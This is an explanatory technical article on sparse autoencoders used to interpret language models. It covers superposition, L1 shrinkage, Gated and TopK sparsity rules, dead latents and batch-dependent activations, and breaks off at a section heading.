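# How sparsity rules and batch statistics shape the features a sparse autoencoder learns

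## What a sparse autoencoder computes and how its activations are defined

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It takes a vector of numbers from inside the larger network and reconstructs it as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one recognisable thing, such as Arabic script or a stretch of DNA, so that a person can read off what the larger network represents at that point. The directions the autoencoder learns depend heavily on how its designer limits the number used in each sum, and several designs apply that limit to many inputs jointly.

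The larger network is usually a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token from layer to layer. Each block of the network updates this vector, called the residual stream state, by adding its own output to it (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Some blocks also compute neurons, which are single numbers, each produced by a non-linear function. A sparse autoencoder can take either the residual stream state or the list of neuron values as input. Each input is therefore one token's vector at one place in the network, and it carries information about earlier words.

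### Why single neurons respond to several concepts

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret individually. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained a network to compress five synthetic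 features of unequal importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network represented four, arranged in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

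In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72°) on each of its two neighbours and at about −0.81 on the other two features. Elhage and colleagues call these false readings interference. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative bias can remove the 0.31s as well. Interference becomes a serious problem when two features occur together. The arrangement therefore depends on sparsity, which makes such overlaps rare. For example, two independent features that are each present on 10% of inputs occur together on 1% of them.

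A network in superposition may still fail to represent some features, and no autoencoder can recover features that the network doesn't represent. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same toy model and distinguishes a partial phase, in which directions overlap but the network represents only some features, from a full phase, in which it represents all of them.

It is still an open question whether superposition makes neurons polysemantic in large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still classes this as a hypothesis and points out that methods of this kind can find interpretable directions even where no superposition exists. Bricken and colleagues show with a simple example that training can favour polysemantic neurons without superposition. Take a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally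 common, mutually exclusive features, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network predicts that case perfectly and otherwise splits its probability equally among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two features, the network always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7. The assumption that a feature is a direction may not always hold either, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points to recent work in which some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single line.

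A sparse autoencoder is designed to separate features that a network stores in superposition. It assumes that each input is a sum of a few true features, which are directions the network itself uses, plus some noise. If so, the autoencoder should find those directions and measure how strongly each is present. Barez and colleagues note that theory guarantees recovery (up to reordering and rescaling) only when the true directions are close enough to perpendicular, and that language models probably violate this condition. In practice, training twice from different random starting points often yields dictionaries that share fewer than half of their directions. It is therefore useful to distinguish a true feature from a *latent*, which is one hidden unit of the autoencoder and may or may not match a true feature.

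### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let x be an input with d numbers, and let the autoencoder have m latents, with m usually much larger than d. Bricken and colleagues worked with 512 neurons and up to 131,072 latents, and studied a version with 4,096 most closely. Each latent i has an encoder direction eᵢ, a bias cᵢ and a decoder direction vᵢ. All latents share an offset b, which the autoencoder subtracts from the input at the start and adds back at the end. The computation has three steps:

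$$z_i = e_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i$$

$$f_i = \sigma(z)_i$$

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i \, v_i$$

The dot product in the top line measures how far the input points along the latent's encoder direction, and the result zᵢ is the latent's *pre-activation*. The function σ is the sparsity rule, which sets most of the pre-activations to zero. Its output for latent i is the *activation* fᵢ, and a latent fires when its activation is above zero. The decoder multiplies the decoder direction of each latent that fired by that latent's activation, then adds up the results to give the reconstruction x̂.

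A latent's encoder and decoder directions can differ. In a replication described in a comment published with Bricken and colleagues' paper, interpretability researcher Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between the two. His explanation is that the encoder direction has to detect the feature while avoiding interference from similar features, whereas the decoder direction only has to approximate the feature itself.

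Training adjusts all these quantities to lower a loss:

$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \, S(f)$$

The left-hand term is the squared distance between input and reconstruction. S(f) is a penalty that grows as activations become less sparse, and λ sets its weight. The penalty is optional because some sparsity rules limit the number of active latents by construction. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, includes another optional term in the loss to keep latents in use.

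Sparsity is needed because, with more latents than dimensions, infinitely many combinations of activations can reconstruct the same vector. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) warns that without a sparsity term, the autoencoder could reconstruct its inputs well without separating the features in them. Finding the sparsest combination of given directions that exactly reconstructs a vector is a compressed sensing problem. It is NP-hard, meaning that no known efficient method always solves it. An encoder approximates the solution in a single pass. Bricken and colleagues see this as an advantage beyond the computation it saves, because a stronger search might recover features that the language model could never use, since it cannot run such a search either.

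Only the product of fᵢ and vᵢ affects the reconstruction, so designers commonly fix the length of vᵢ at 1 to give fᵢ a definite scale. The size of an activation carries information beyond whether the latent fires. One latent that Bricken and colleagues examined fires mainly on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. The Arabic share is 25% among the latent's weakest activations and 98% among activations above 5. A rule that cuts off small values would therefore remove many activations on other text, along with some on Arabic. The researchers also found that subtracting the latent's contribution made the language model worse at predicting Arabic tokens, so the latent affects the model's output as well as tracking its input.

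### How researchers measure the result

L0 is the number of latents that fire on an input, usually averaged over many inputs. A latent's firing frequency is the share of inputs on which it fires.

A dead latent is one that has stopped firing on any input over a long stretch of training data. The length of that stretch varies between studies. In the 4,096-latent autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues studied most, 168 latents fired on none of 100 million tokens, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. Barez and colleagues mention a firing frequency below 0.01%, or one token in 10,000, as a possible cut-off, but say it should vary with the setting. In one of Bricken and colleagues' runs, the better of two clusters of latents fired on around one token in 100,000, so most of that cluster would count as dead under this cut-off. Because definitions differ, counts of dead latents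 from different papers are hard to compare.

For reconstruction quality the usual figure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the inputs:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Both sums run over the same inputs, and x̄ is their mean. An autoencoder that reconstructs every input exactly scores 0, and one that always returns x̄ scores 1.

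A small reconstruction error can still affect something the language model relies on, so researchers also replace x with x̂ inside the model, run the remaining layers, and record how much the next-token loss rises. Bricken and colleagues compared this rise with the rise from setting the layer's output to zero. With their 4,096-latent autoencoder, the rise was 21% as large, which they report as 79% of the loss recovered; the version with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. They advise interpreting such percentages very cautiously, since each further gain probably requires many more rare features than the one before. They also looked for a single number that would distinguish good autoencoders from bad ones and did not find one. Barez and colleagues report a similar result from later benchmarks, where better reconstruction at equal sparsity does not reliably make an autoencoder more useful for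 other tasks.

### Sparse for each input, sparse for each latent

A small made-up example helps to keep L0 and firing frequency apart. It has three inputs, four latents and the following pre-activations:

| Input | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| C | 6 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A plain ReLU keeps every positive value, so all twelve entries fire. L0 is 4 for each input, and every latent has a firing frequency of 100%. Shu and colleagues observe that a ReLU removes negative values but keeps small positive ones, and something else has to remove those.

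Sparsity per input means that few entries survive in each row of the table, and sparsity per latent means that few survive in each column. Both count the same surviving entries, so mean L0 equals m times the mean firing frequency. But those entries can be spread evenly over inputs and unevenly over latents, or the reverse. If we keep only the largest entry in each row, L0 is 1 for every input, but latent 1 holds the largest entry in all three rows. It fires on every input, so its firing doesn't distinguish between them, and the other three latents never fire. If we instead keep all of row A and delete the entries in the other two, each latent fires on a third of the inputs, but A has four active latents and B and C have none.

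An autoencoder can therefore have a low L0 and still contain latents that are always active. Ayonrinde treats sparsity as the allocation of a limited number of nonzero entries, which a designer can cap per row, per column, or only in total.

### Three ways to decide whether a latent fires

Take the entry 2.5 in the table, latent 2 on input C. Whether it survives depends on what the sparsity rule compares it with.

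Under some sparsity rules, whether a latent is active depends only on its own pre-activation, not on the other latents or the other inputs. For example, a ReLU keeps a pre-activation of 2.5 because it is above zero, while a fixed threshold of 3 would set it to zero.

Other rules, such as TopK, rank the latents on the same input against each other. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input. In row C, latent 2's pre-activation of 2.5 is the second largest, after 6, so latent 2 stays active under a limit of two. If latent 3's pre-activation on the same input rose from 0.8 to 2.6, latent 2 would drop to zero even though its own pre-activation had not changed.

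A third group of rules ranks entries across different inputs. The main example is BatchTopK, which shares a sparsity budget across a batch. Input C's pre-activation of 2.5 ranks seventh among all twelve entries, so a budget of six excludes it. If input A is replaced with one whose four pre-activations are all below 2, the 2.5 rises to fourth place and fires, even though input C's text, vector and pre-activations have not changed. An activation is *batch-dependent* if its value for one input can change when the other inputs in the batch change. Rules that cap the columns also produce batch-dependent activations, since they rank each latent's values over all the inputs in the batch.

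The other inputs in the batch therefore matter. To train a sparse autoencoder, researchers run the language model over a large body of text, collect the token vectors, shuffle them, and split them into batches of a thousand or more. Ayonrinde, for example, took vectors from the small language model GPT-2 in contexts of 64 tokens, shuffled them, and trained on batches of 1,536. Shuffling keeps the autoencoder from learning patterns that come only from the order of the data. It also means that the other tokens in a token's batch mostly come from unrelated texts.

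A single prompt has one subject and usually one language, so its tokens are much less varied than those in a shuffled batch. If Arabic script makes up 0.13% of tokens, as in the data that Bricken and colleagues used, a shuffled batch of 1,536 tokens contains about two Arabic tokens on average. An Arabic prompt of the same length consists almost entirely of Arabic tokens. A latent for Arabic script that had high pre-activations on only a few tokens per batch during training would now have them on hundreds of tokens at once, all competing for the same fixed number of nonzero activations.

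## The L1 penalty: activations shrunk toward zero

The sparse autoencoders that researchers trained on language models in 2023 had no cap on the number of active latents and didn't rank latents against each other. They combined a ReLU with an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the sizes of all activations:

$$S(f) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} |f_i|$$

A ReLU never returns a negative number, so this is simply the sum of the activations. The penalty acts only during training.

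Designers want to keep L0 small, but training uses gradient descent, which makes small adjustments in whichever direction lowers the loss. L0 changes in whole steps, so it gives gradient descent no slope to follow, while the L1 penalty has a slope at every positive value. However, the L1 penalty also depends on how large each activation is. Activations of 100 and 0.1 each add one to L0, but the larger one adds a thousand times as much to the L1 penalty.

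### The autoencoders of 2023

Bricken and colleagues trained their L1 autoencoders on the neuron values of a one-layer transformer for 8 billion tokens. One of the researchers then scored the interpretability of 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He rated weak and strong activations separately, on a scale up to 14. The median score was 12 for the latents and 0 for the neurons, where 0 meant that he couldn't form a hypothesis about what the neuron represented.

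In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied the method to deeper networks, mainly to the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open language models. Each latent used the same direction for encoding and decoding. They had a language model describe each latent from text that activated it, then use the description to predict the latent's activations on other text. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Latents scored far higher than principal components, random directions or single dimensions of the residual stream, but the advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one.

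They also tested whether latents affect the model's output. The model had to complete sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", where the answer is a name from earlier in the text. They replaced the activations of a few latents at a time with those from a sentence containing a different name, and measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the other sentence. Getting equally close took fewer changes with latents than with principal components. This advantage disappeared when they trained the autoencoder without an L1 penalty, so sparsity contributed to it. But a heavier penalty made the reconstructions less accurate, and even after all the changes, the predictions stayed further from those for the other sentence.

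### Deriving shrinkage for one latent

Part of that inaccuracy follows directly from the loss. Suppose an input contains one true feature at strength a, and a latent has exactly the right decoder direction, with length 1. If the latent's activation is f, the squared reconstruction error is (a − f)², and training minimises

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f, \qquad f \ge 0$$

The slope of this expression with respect to f is −2(a − f) + λ, which is zero at f = a − λ/2. If a is less than λ/2, that value would be negative. The slope is then positive for every permitted f, so the minimum is at zero. Together the two cases give

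$$f = \max\left(0,\; a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

With λ = 4, a feature of strength 10 gets an activation of 8. An activation of 10 would give no error and a penalty of 40, while 8 gives a squared error of 4 and a penalty of 32, for a lower total of 36. A feature weaker than 2 gets an activation of zero.

| True strength | Activation with λ = 4 | Share of the strength lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 100% |
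| 3 | 1 | 67% |
| 10 | 8 | 20% |
| 100 | 98 | 2% |

This systematic underestimation is called shrinkage. Every feature above the cut-off loses the same amount, so weak features lose a much larger share of their strength. A ReLU encoder with a bias of −2 can produce the values in the table, because it subtracts 2 from every reading and sets negative results to zero. This removes weak readings, which may be noise, but also lowers strong ones that the autoencoder had detected correctly.

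### Why the length of the decoder direction matters

The derivation assumes that the decoder direction has length 1. Without that condition, training can make the penalty arbitrarily small by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder vectors to match. For example, replacing an activation of 10 and a decoder vector of length 1 with an activation of 0.1 and a vector of length 100 gives the same reconstruction, but with λ = 4 the penalty falls from 40 to 0.4. The same latents still fire on the same inputs, so sparsity has not increased, and the penalty no longer pushes latents to switch off.

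Both groups in 2023 closed this loophole by fixing the length of every decoder direction at 1. Bricken and colleagues at first let each training step change the lengths and then reset them to 1, which threw away part of the step. They got a slightly lower loss when they instead removed, before each step, the part of the adjustment that would change the lengths.

The other remedy leaves the lengths free and includes them in the penalty:

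$$S(f) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i \, \lVert v_i \rVert$$

Halving an activation and doubling the length of its decoder vector now leaves the penalty unchanged. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes this new penalty as the most important change the company had made to its training method since Bricken and colleagues' work. After training, the researchers rescaled each latent so that its decoder vector had length 1 again, which leaves reconstructions unchanged and makes activations comparable across latents.

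This closes the loophole but doesn't prevent shrinkage. The derivation still holds with the product of activation and length in place of f, and Anthropic listed shrinkage as something to improve. The penalty also controls L0 only loosely. In the same update, with λ = 5 and 131,072 latents, an average of 39 latents fired on the neurons of a one-layer model, 70 on the neurons of one layer in a four-layer model, and 33 on that model's residual stream. In some cases, training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the error and the L1 penalty by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%. A designer who wants a particular L0 therefore has to find the right λ by trial and error.

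### Shrinkage in trained autoencoders

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, trained autoencoders with 2,048 latents on each of the six layers of Pythia-70M. According to the one-latent derivation, their settings should reduce every activation by about 0.5. In the first five layers, the reconstructions were on average only 84% to 89% as long as the inputs, while in the last layer the lengths nearly matched. Short reconstructions alone don't prove shrinkage, because an autoencoder that misses some features entirely also returns vectors that are too short.

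To see how much they could repair, Wright and Sharkey gave each latent an adjustable scale and continued training without the penalty. They froze the encoder so that the same latents would fire on the same tokens. Adjusting only the scales lowered the squared error by 6%. It also removed 16% of the rise in perplexity (a measure of how poorly the language model predicts the next token) that occurs when reconstructions replace the original vectors. Adjusting the decoder directions as well raised these figures to 9% and 24%. When they let the encoder change too, so many more latents fired that the sparsity was largely lost.

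The corrections partly agreed with the derivation. Latents with weaker activations needed a larger relative increase, as the formula predicts, but so did latents that fired more often, and the formula doesn't include firing frequency. The derivation treats each latent in isolation, whereas the latents of a trained autoencoder overlap and interfere with each other, so the derivation explains the direction of the error better than its exact size.

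### Wrong sizes or a worse dictionary

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether shrinkage is the only fault of L1 training. They compared ReLU autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty to TopK autoencoders, which need no penalty. If shrinkage were the only fault, correcting the ReLU autoencoders' activations would make them perform as well as the TopK autoencoders.

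They first ran each autoencoder normally and recorded which latents fired on each input. Then they froze the decoder and that selection of latents, and searched for the positive activations that gave the smallest squared error. This test is more flexible than Wright and Sharkey's scaling, since each activation on each input can take its own best value. In the ReLU autoencoders the activations rose on average, as expected if the penalty had made them too small. In the TopK autoencoders they changed less and in no consistent direction.

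The new values improved reconstruction in both types but closed only part of the gap between them. The rest must come from the two things the test held fixed, the choice of latents for each input and the decoder directions. L1 training therefore seems to produce a worse dictionary as well as activations of the wrong size, although this experiment can't separate the effect of poor directions from that of a poor choice of latents.

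The L1 penalty could also distort the decoder directions when features occur together. Suppose two features at right angles are each present at strength 1 on the same input. With two latents that match them exactly, the activations add up to 2. If each decoder direction is tilted 10° toward the other, both latents still fire and the reconstruction is still exact, but each activation only needs to be 0.86, so the sum falls to 1.73. When one of the features occurs alone, its tilted latent fails to reconstruct about 3% of the input's squared length. If the features occur together often enough, the lower penalty outweighs this error, and training moves the decoder directions away from the true features without making the activations any sparser. Correcting the activation sizes afterwards would not fix the directions.

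### Gated autoencoders

The encoder of a ReLU autoencoder has two jobs. It decides whether a latent fires, for which some pressure toward sparsity is necessary, and it estimates how strongly the feature is present, where the same pressure causes shrinkage. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 paper from Google DeepMind, gave each job its own computation. For latent i with encoder direction eᵢ, the gate is

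$$\pi_i = e_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i$$

and the activation is

$$f_i = \begin{cases} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(s_i \, e_i \cdot (x - b) + h_i\big) & \text{if } \pi_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Both computations use the same encoder direction, but the estimate of size has its own scale sᵢ and bias hᵢ, which adds only two numbers per latent. When the researchers gave the two computations separate directions, the results became slightly worse.

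Training the gate takes some care. It is either open or closed, so like L0 it gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The researchers therefore apply the L1 penalty to the positive part of πᵢ. On its own, that would simply close every gate, so they also require the positive gate values to reconstruct the input:

$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_i) + \lVert x - \hat{x}_{\text{gate}} \rVert^2$$

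x̂ is the ordinary reconstruction from the activations, and x̂ with the subscript "gate" is the reconstruction from the gate values. For a single latent, the last two terms are the same trade-off as in the derivation above. With λ = 4, a feature of strength 10 gets a gate value of 8, and a feature of strength 1.5 gets no positive gate value. This shrinkage does no harm because the autoencoder uses only whether the gate value is above zero. The size estimate has no penalty, so it can return the full 10.

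The gate's reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so the gate's shrunken values cannot change the decoder directions. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues unfroze the copy, performance fell. This fits the view that an L1 penalty harms the dictionary when the penalty can influence the decoder directions.

"Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" compared Gated and ordinary L1 autoencoders on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, at several places inside each of the larger two. A Gated autoencoder needs up to 50% more computation per training step, so the ordinary ones were given 50% more latents. The Gated autoencoders still recovered more of the language model's performance at every level of sparsity. At many places they needed only about half as many active latents for the same result. Their reconstructions showed almost no bias in length, while those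 of the ordinary autoencoders became shorter as λ increased.

Another experiment separated the effect of shrinkage from that of the dictionary. The researchers took an ordinary L1 autoencoder for the one-layer model, froze its encoder and decoder directions, and trained only a new scale and bias for estimating activation sizes. This removed the shrinkage but produced only a small part of the improvement seen with a Gated autoencoder of the same width, so most of the Gated autoencoder's gain must come from better directions. Gao and colleagues' comparison with TopK supports the same conclusion by a different method.

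Better reconstruction did not clearly make the latents easier to understand. Raters judged 342 latents, mostly without knowing which design each came from, and rated them interpretable (2 points), possibly interpretable (1) or not interpretable (0). Gated latents scored 0.13 points higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). Every rater was either one of the paper's authors or a colleague of theirs.

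A simpler fix may also close some of the gap in reconstruction. Ordinary L1 autoencoders tend to have many weakly active latents, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues consider it plausible that removing these after training would help. Gao and colleagues found that training with a low L1 penalty and applying a cut-off afterwards was sometimes better than reaching a similar sparsity with a higher penalty.

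### L1 training since 2024

Anthropic's interpretability team, which had used the L1 penalty in its own work, reported on its Transformer Circuits Thread that switching from L1 to either Gated or TopK autoencoders significantly improved reconstruction at a given L0. The two alternatives performed about equally well.

By January 2025 the team had replaced both the ReLU and the L1 penalty. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a set-up with JumpReLU, which leaves a value unchanged above a threshold and sets it to zero below. The penalty still includes the length of the decoder vector, but it now levels off as activations grow:

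$$S(f) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \tanh\big(4 \, f_i \, \lVert v_i \rVert\big)$$

With a decoder vector of length 1, an activation of 0.5 adds 0.96 to this sum, and an activation of 10 adds almost exactly 1. Shrinking a large activation therefore barely reduces the sum, which removes most of the incentive to do so. The sum also tracks the number of active latents much more closely than the L1 penalty does, and other JumpReLU autoencoders penalise that number directly.

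Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, the guide to a software library for training these autoencoders, likewise describes JumpReLU as state of the art and possibly better than BatchTopK, though harder to train. An L1 term may still be useful beyond enforcing sparsity, because it can make a dictionary's important latents more reproducible across training runs.

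## TopK: a fixed number of active latents for every input

With TopK, the designer chooses the number of active latents, k, directly instead of finding the right λ by trial and error. On every input, the autoencoder keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. The loss then needs no sparsity penalty, so it doesn't shrink the activations.

### From handwritten digits to GPT-4

Makhzani and Frey (2013) introduced this rule for images in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, about a decade before it was used on language models. Some earlier autoencoders penalised latents for firing too often across the training set, which didn't guarantee a sparse representation of any single image. Makhzani and Frey instead fixed the number of active latents per image and used no other non-linear function. They trained a simple classifier on the activations. On a standard set of handwritten digits, with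 1,000 latents, its error rate was 1.54% at k = 40, 1.35% at k = 25 and 2.10% at k = 10, compared with 7.20% for a classifier that used the raw pixels.

The choice of k also changed what the latents represented. At k = 100 they responded to small local marks, and at k = 40 they responded to longer strokes. At k = 10 each latent covered so much of a digit that the autoencoder no longer divided the digit into parts.

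Makhzani and Frey also worked out when the k largest pre-activations are certain to belong to the right latents. Suppose an input is an exact sum of k directions of length 1, with strengths from a₁ (the largest) down to aₖ (the smallest), and that each latent reads the input along its own direction. Let μ be the largest overlap (absolute dot product) between any two directions in the dictionary. Overlap can lower the reading of a direction that is present to aₖ − kμa₁ at worst, and can raise the reading of an absent one to kμa₁ at most. The selection is therefore correct if

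$$k\mu \le \frac{a_k}{2a_1}$$

With equal strengths and k = 32, μ must be at most 1/64, or about 0.016. Realistic dictionaries probably exceed this by a wide margin. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built synthetic data with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and the overlap between a feature and its closest neighbour averaged about 0.15. The selection can still be right when the condition fails, but it is not guaranteed to be.

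Gao and colleagues applied the rule to large language models, training TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 small and on a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture, including GPT-4 itself. The largest autoencoder had 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens. On GPT-2 small, TopK reconstructed vectors better than a ReLU with an L1 penalty at the same L0 and about as well as a Gated autoencoder. Its advantage over the ReLU grew with the number of latents, and was larger when measured by the reconstructions' effect on the language model's predictions.

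Gao and colleagues also replaced the residual stream at one layer of GPT-4 with reconstructions from the 16-million-latent autoencoder. This raised the model's loss to the level they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The loss recovered was 98.2%, but they distrust that figure because the metric's baseline is zeroing the residual stream, which raises the loss so much that even a poor autoencoder scores well.

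### One training step

A training step starts by computing every latent's pre-activation zᵢ. The sparsity rule is then

$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest on this input} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With k = 2, the made-up inputs from the first section become:

| Input | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
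| B | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

TopK keeps the k largest values at full size. Many implementations add a ReLU in case one of them is negative. *AbsTopK* (2025) points out that the ReLU rarely makes a difference, because k is so much smaller than the number of latents that there are nearly always at least k positive values. TopK ranks each input's values separately, so an input's activations don't depend on the rest of the batch.

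The decoder reconstructs the input from the surviving activations, and the squared error is the whole loss. Write r = x − x̂ for the part of the input that the reconstruction misses. For a latent that fires, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i} = -2 f_i \, r, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i} = -2 \,(r \cdot v_i)\,(x - b)$$

Gradient descent steps opposite to these gradients, so it turns the decoder direction vᵢ toward the missing part r. It also changes the encoder direction so that the activation rises if r points along vᵢ and falls if r points against it.

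For a latent outside the top k, the gradients for the encoder and decoder directions are both zero. Its activation is zero, so its decoder direction doesn't affect the reconstruction. A small change to its encoder direction would leave it outside the top k, so the loss wouldn't change either. Latent 3 has a pre-activation of 5 on input A but is outside the top k, so it gets no gradient from A, even if the part of A missing from the reconstruction points exactly along its decoder direction.

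### Latents that stop learning

A latent that misses the top k on one input can still learn from others. If it misses on all of them, as latents 3 and 4 do in the table, it gets no gradient, while the latents that fire keep improving and become harder to displace. Makhzani and Frey saw this problem at k = 15. Early in training, individual latents became tied to groups of similar images, and later steps reinforced only those latents. To counter this, they started with k = 100, lowered it steadily to 15 over the first half of training, and kept it there for the second half.

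Dead latents are a much larger problem in wide autoencoders. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens. In their tests on GPT-2 small, with 2 million latents and k = 32, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. Most of the improvement came from starting training with each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, and from adding an auxiliary loss that gives dead latents a training signal.

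The auxiliary loss works on the missing part r. Among the dead latents only, the autoencoder keeps those with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and uses their decoder directions to produce an estimate r̂ of what the ordinary reconstruction missed. The full loss is

$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \, \lVert r - \hat{r} \rVert^2$$

with α typically 1/32. Live latents take no part in this second ranking, so some dead latents always make the cut and receive gradients. They learn directions that the live latents have failed to capture. As a dead latent's encoder improves, its pre-activation on some inputs can grow large enough to enter the ordinary top k, and the latent is alive again. The extra term adds about 10% to the cost of training and has no role afterwards.

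With both changes, 7% of the latents in the 16-million-latent autoencoder were dead, or about 1.1 million. Gao and colleagues don't report a figure for that autoencoder without the changes. The 90% comes from a smaller autoencoder on a much smaller language model, so comparing it with the 7% doesn't show how much the changes helped.

Other designs need countermeasures against dead latents too. In the same study, the ReLU and Gated autoencoders had no more dead latents than the TopK ones, but the researchers had reset dead latents in the ReLU and Gated autoencoders four times during training. The auxiliary loss remains common. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) uses a simplified version, and *Mind the Tail* (2026) adds it when training TopK autoencoders on an image model.

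### A zero may only mean that other latents were larger

On input A, latent 3 has a pre-activation of 5, which is higher than any pre-activation on input B. With k = 2, TopK sets it to zero but keeps latent 2's pre-activation of 3 on B. The rule acts like a threshold that changes with each input. This threshold lies between 5 and 7 on A, between 2 and 3 on B, and between 0.8 and 2.5 on C.

Latent 3 is therefore zero on both A, where its pre-activation is 5, and C, where it is 0.8. Someone who sees only the activations can't tell these cases apart. A latent can also drop to zero only because others on the same input have risen.

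Trained autoencoders show signs of this displacement. Among the latents that fire most often in GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found one that fires on about 40% of tokens and grows stronger toward the end of a text, and another that fires on about 35% and grows stronger toward the beginning. Both seem to track position, which varies gradually, and Gao and colleagues think TopK probably cuts off their lower values. If so, a zero for the first latent would not show that a token comes early in the text.

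Reading pre-activations instead doesn't solve the problem. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders with about 66,000 latents on three layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B. When they counted only the selected latents, TopK had a better trade-off between error and sparsity than an L1 penalty, and matched their own method, which adjusts each latent's bias to control how often it fires. But when they counted every latent with a positive pre-activation, TopK did much worse than their method. At k = 300, a typical TopK latent also had positive pre-activations on a larger share of tokens than a typical latent trained with their method. Much of TopK's sparsity therefore comes from the ranking, and many positive pre-activations may be interference rather than features that the ranking pushed out.

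A constant L0 can also hide changes in which latents fire. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), random noise on the pre-activations changed which latents TopK selected but not how many. With JumpReLU, the noise changed L0, which at one point fell to 122 against a target of 256.

### Inputs with fewer or more than k features

TopK uses the same number of latents for simple and complicated inputs. Suppose an input contains a single feature at strength 10. Latent 1's decoder direction matches that feature exactly, and latent 2 represents a different feature whose direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the first. If each pre-activation is the input's projection onto that latent's decoder direction, the pre-activations are 10 and 3. The reconstruction is exact with k = 1, but with k = 2 latent 2 also fires even though its feature is absent, and the squared error rises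 from 0 to 9.

Training can reduce this error by turning latent 2's encoder direction away from the first feature, or by splitting the feature between the two latents. But every input still activates k latents unless fewer than k pre-activations are positive, which almost never happens. A weak activation on a simple input may therefore be there only to fill the fixed count. Gao and colleagues call the fixed count probably suboptimal and would prefer to limit the average number of active latents, as BatchTopK later did.

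The opposite problem arises when an input needs more than k latents. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) generated five clusters of points in a 128-dimensional space, each representing one concept. The points varied along 6 dimensions in the first cluster and along 14, 30, 62 and 126 in the others. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders used more latents on the clusters with more dimensions, while TopK used the same number on all of them. TopK's error on a cluster fell below 20% of that cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions.

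Every point in that test belonged to exactly one cluster, so the data were much simpler than a language model's vectors. But the researchers found a similar pattern in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, where different parts of speech needed different values of k.

### Changing k after training

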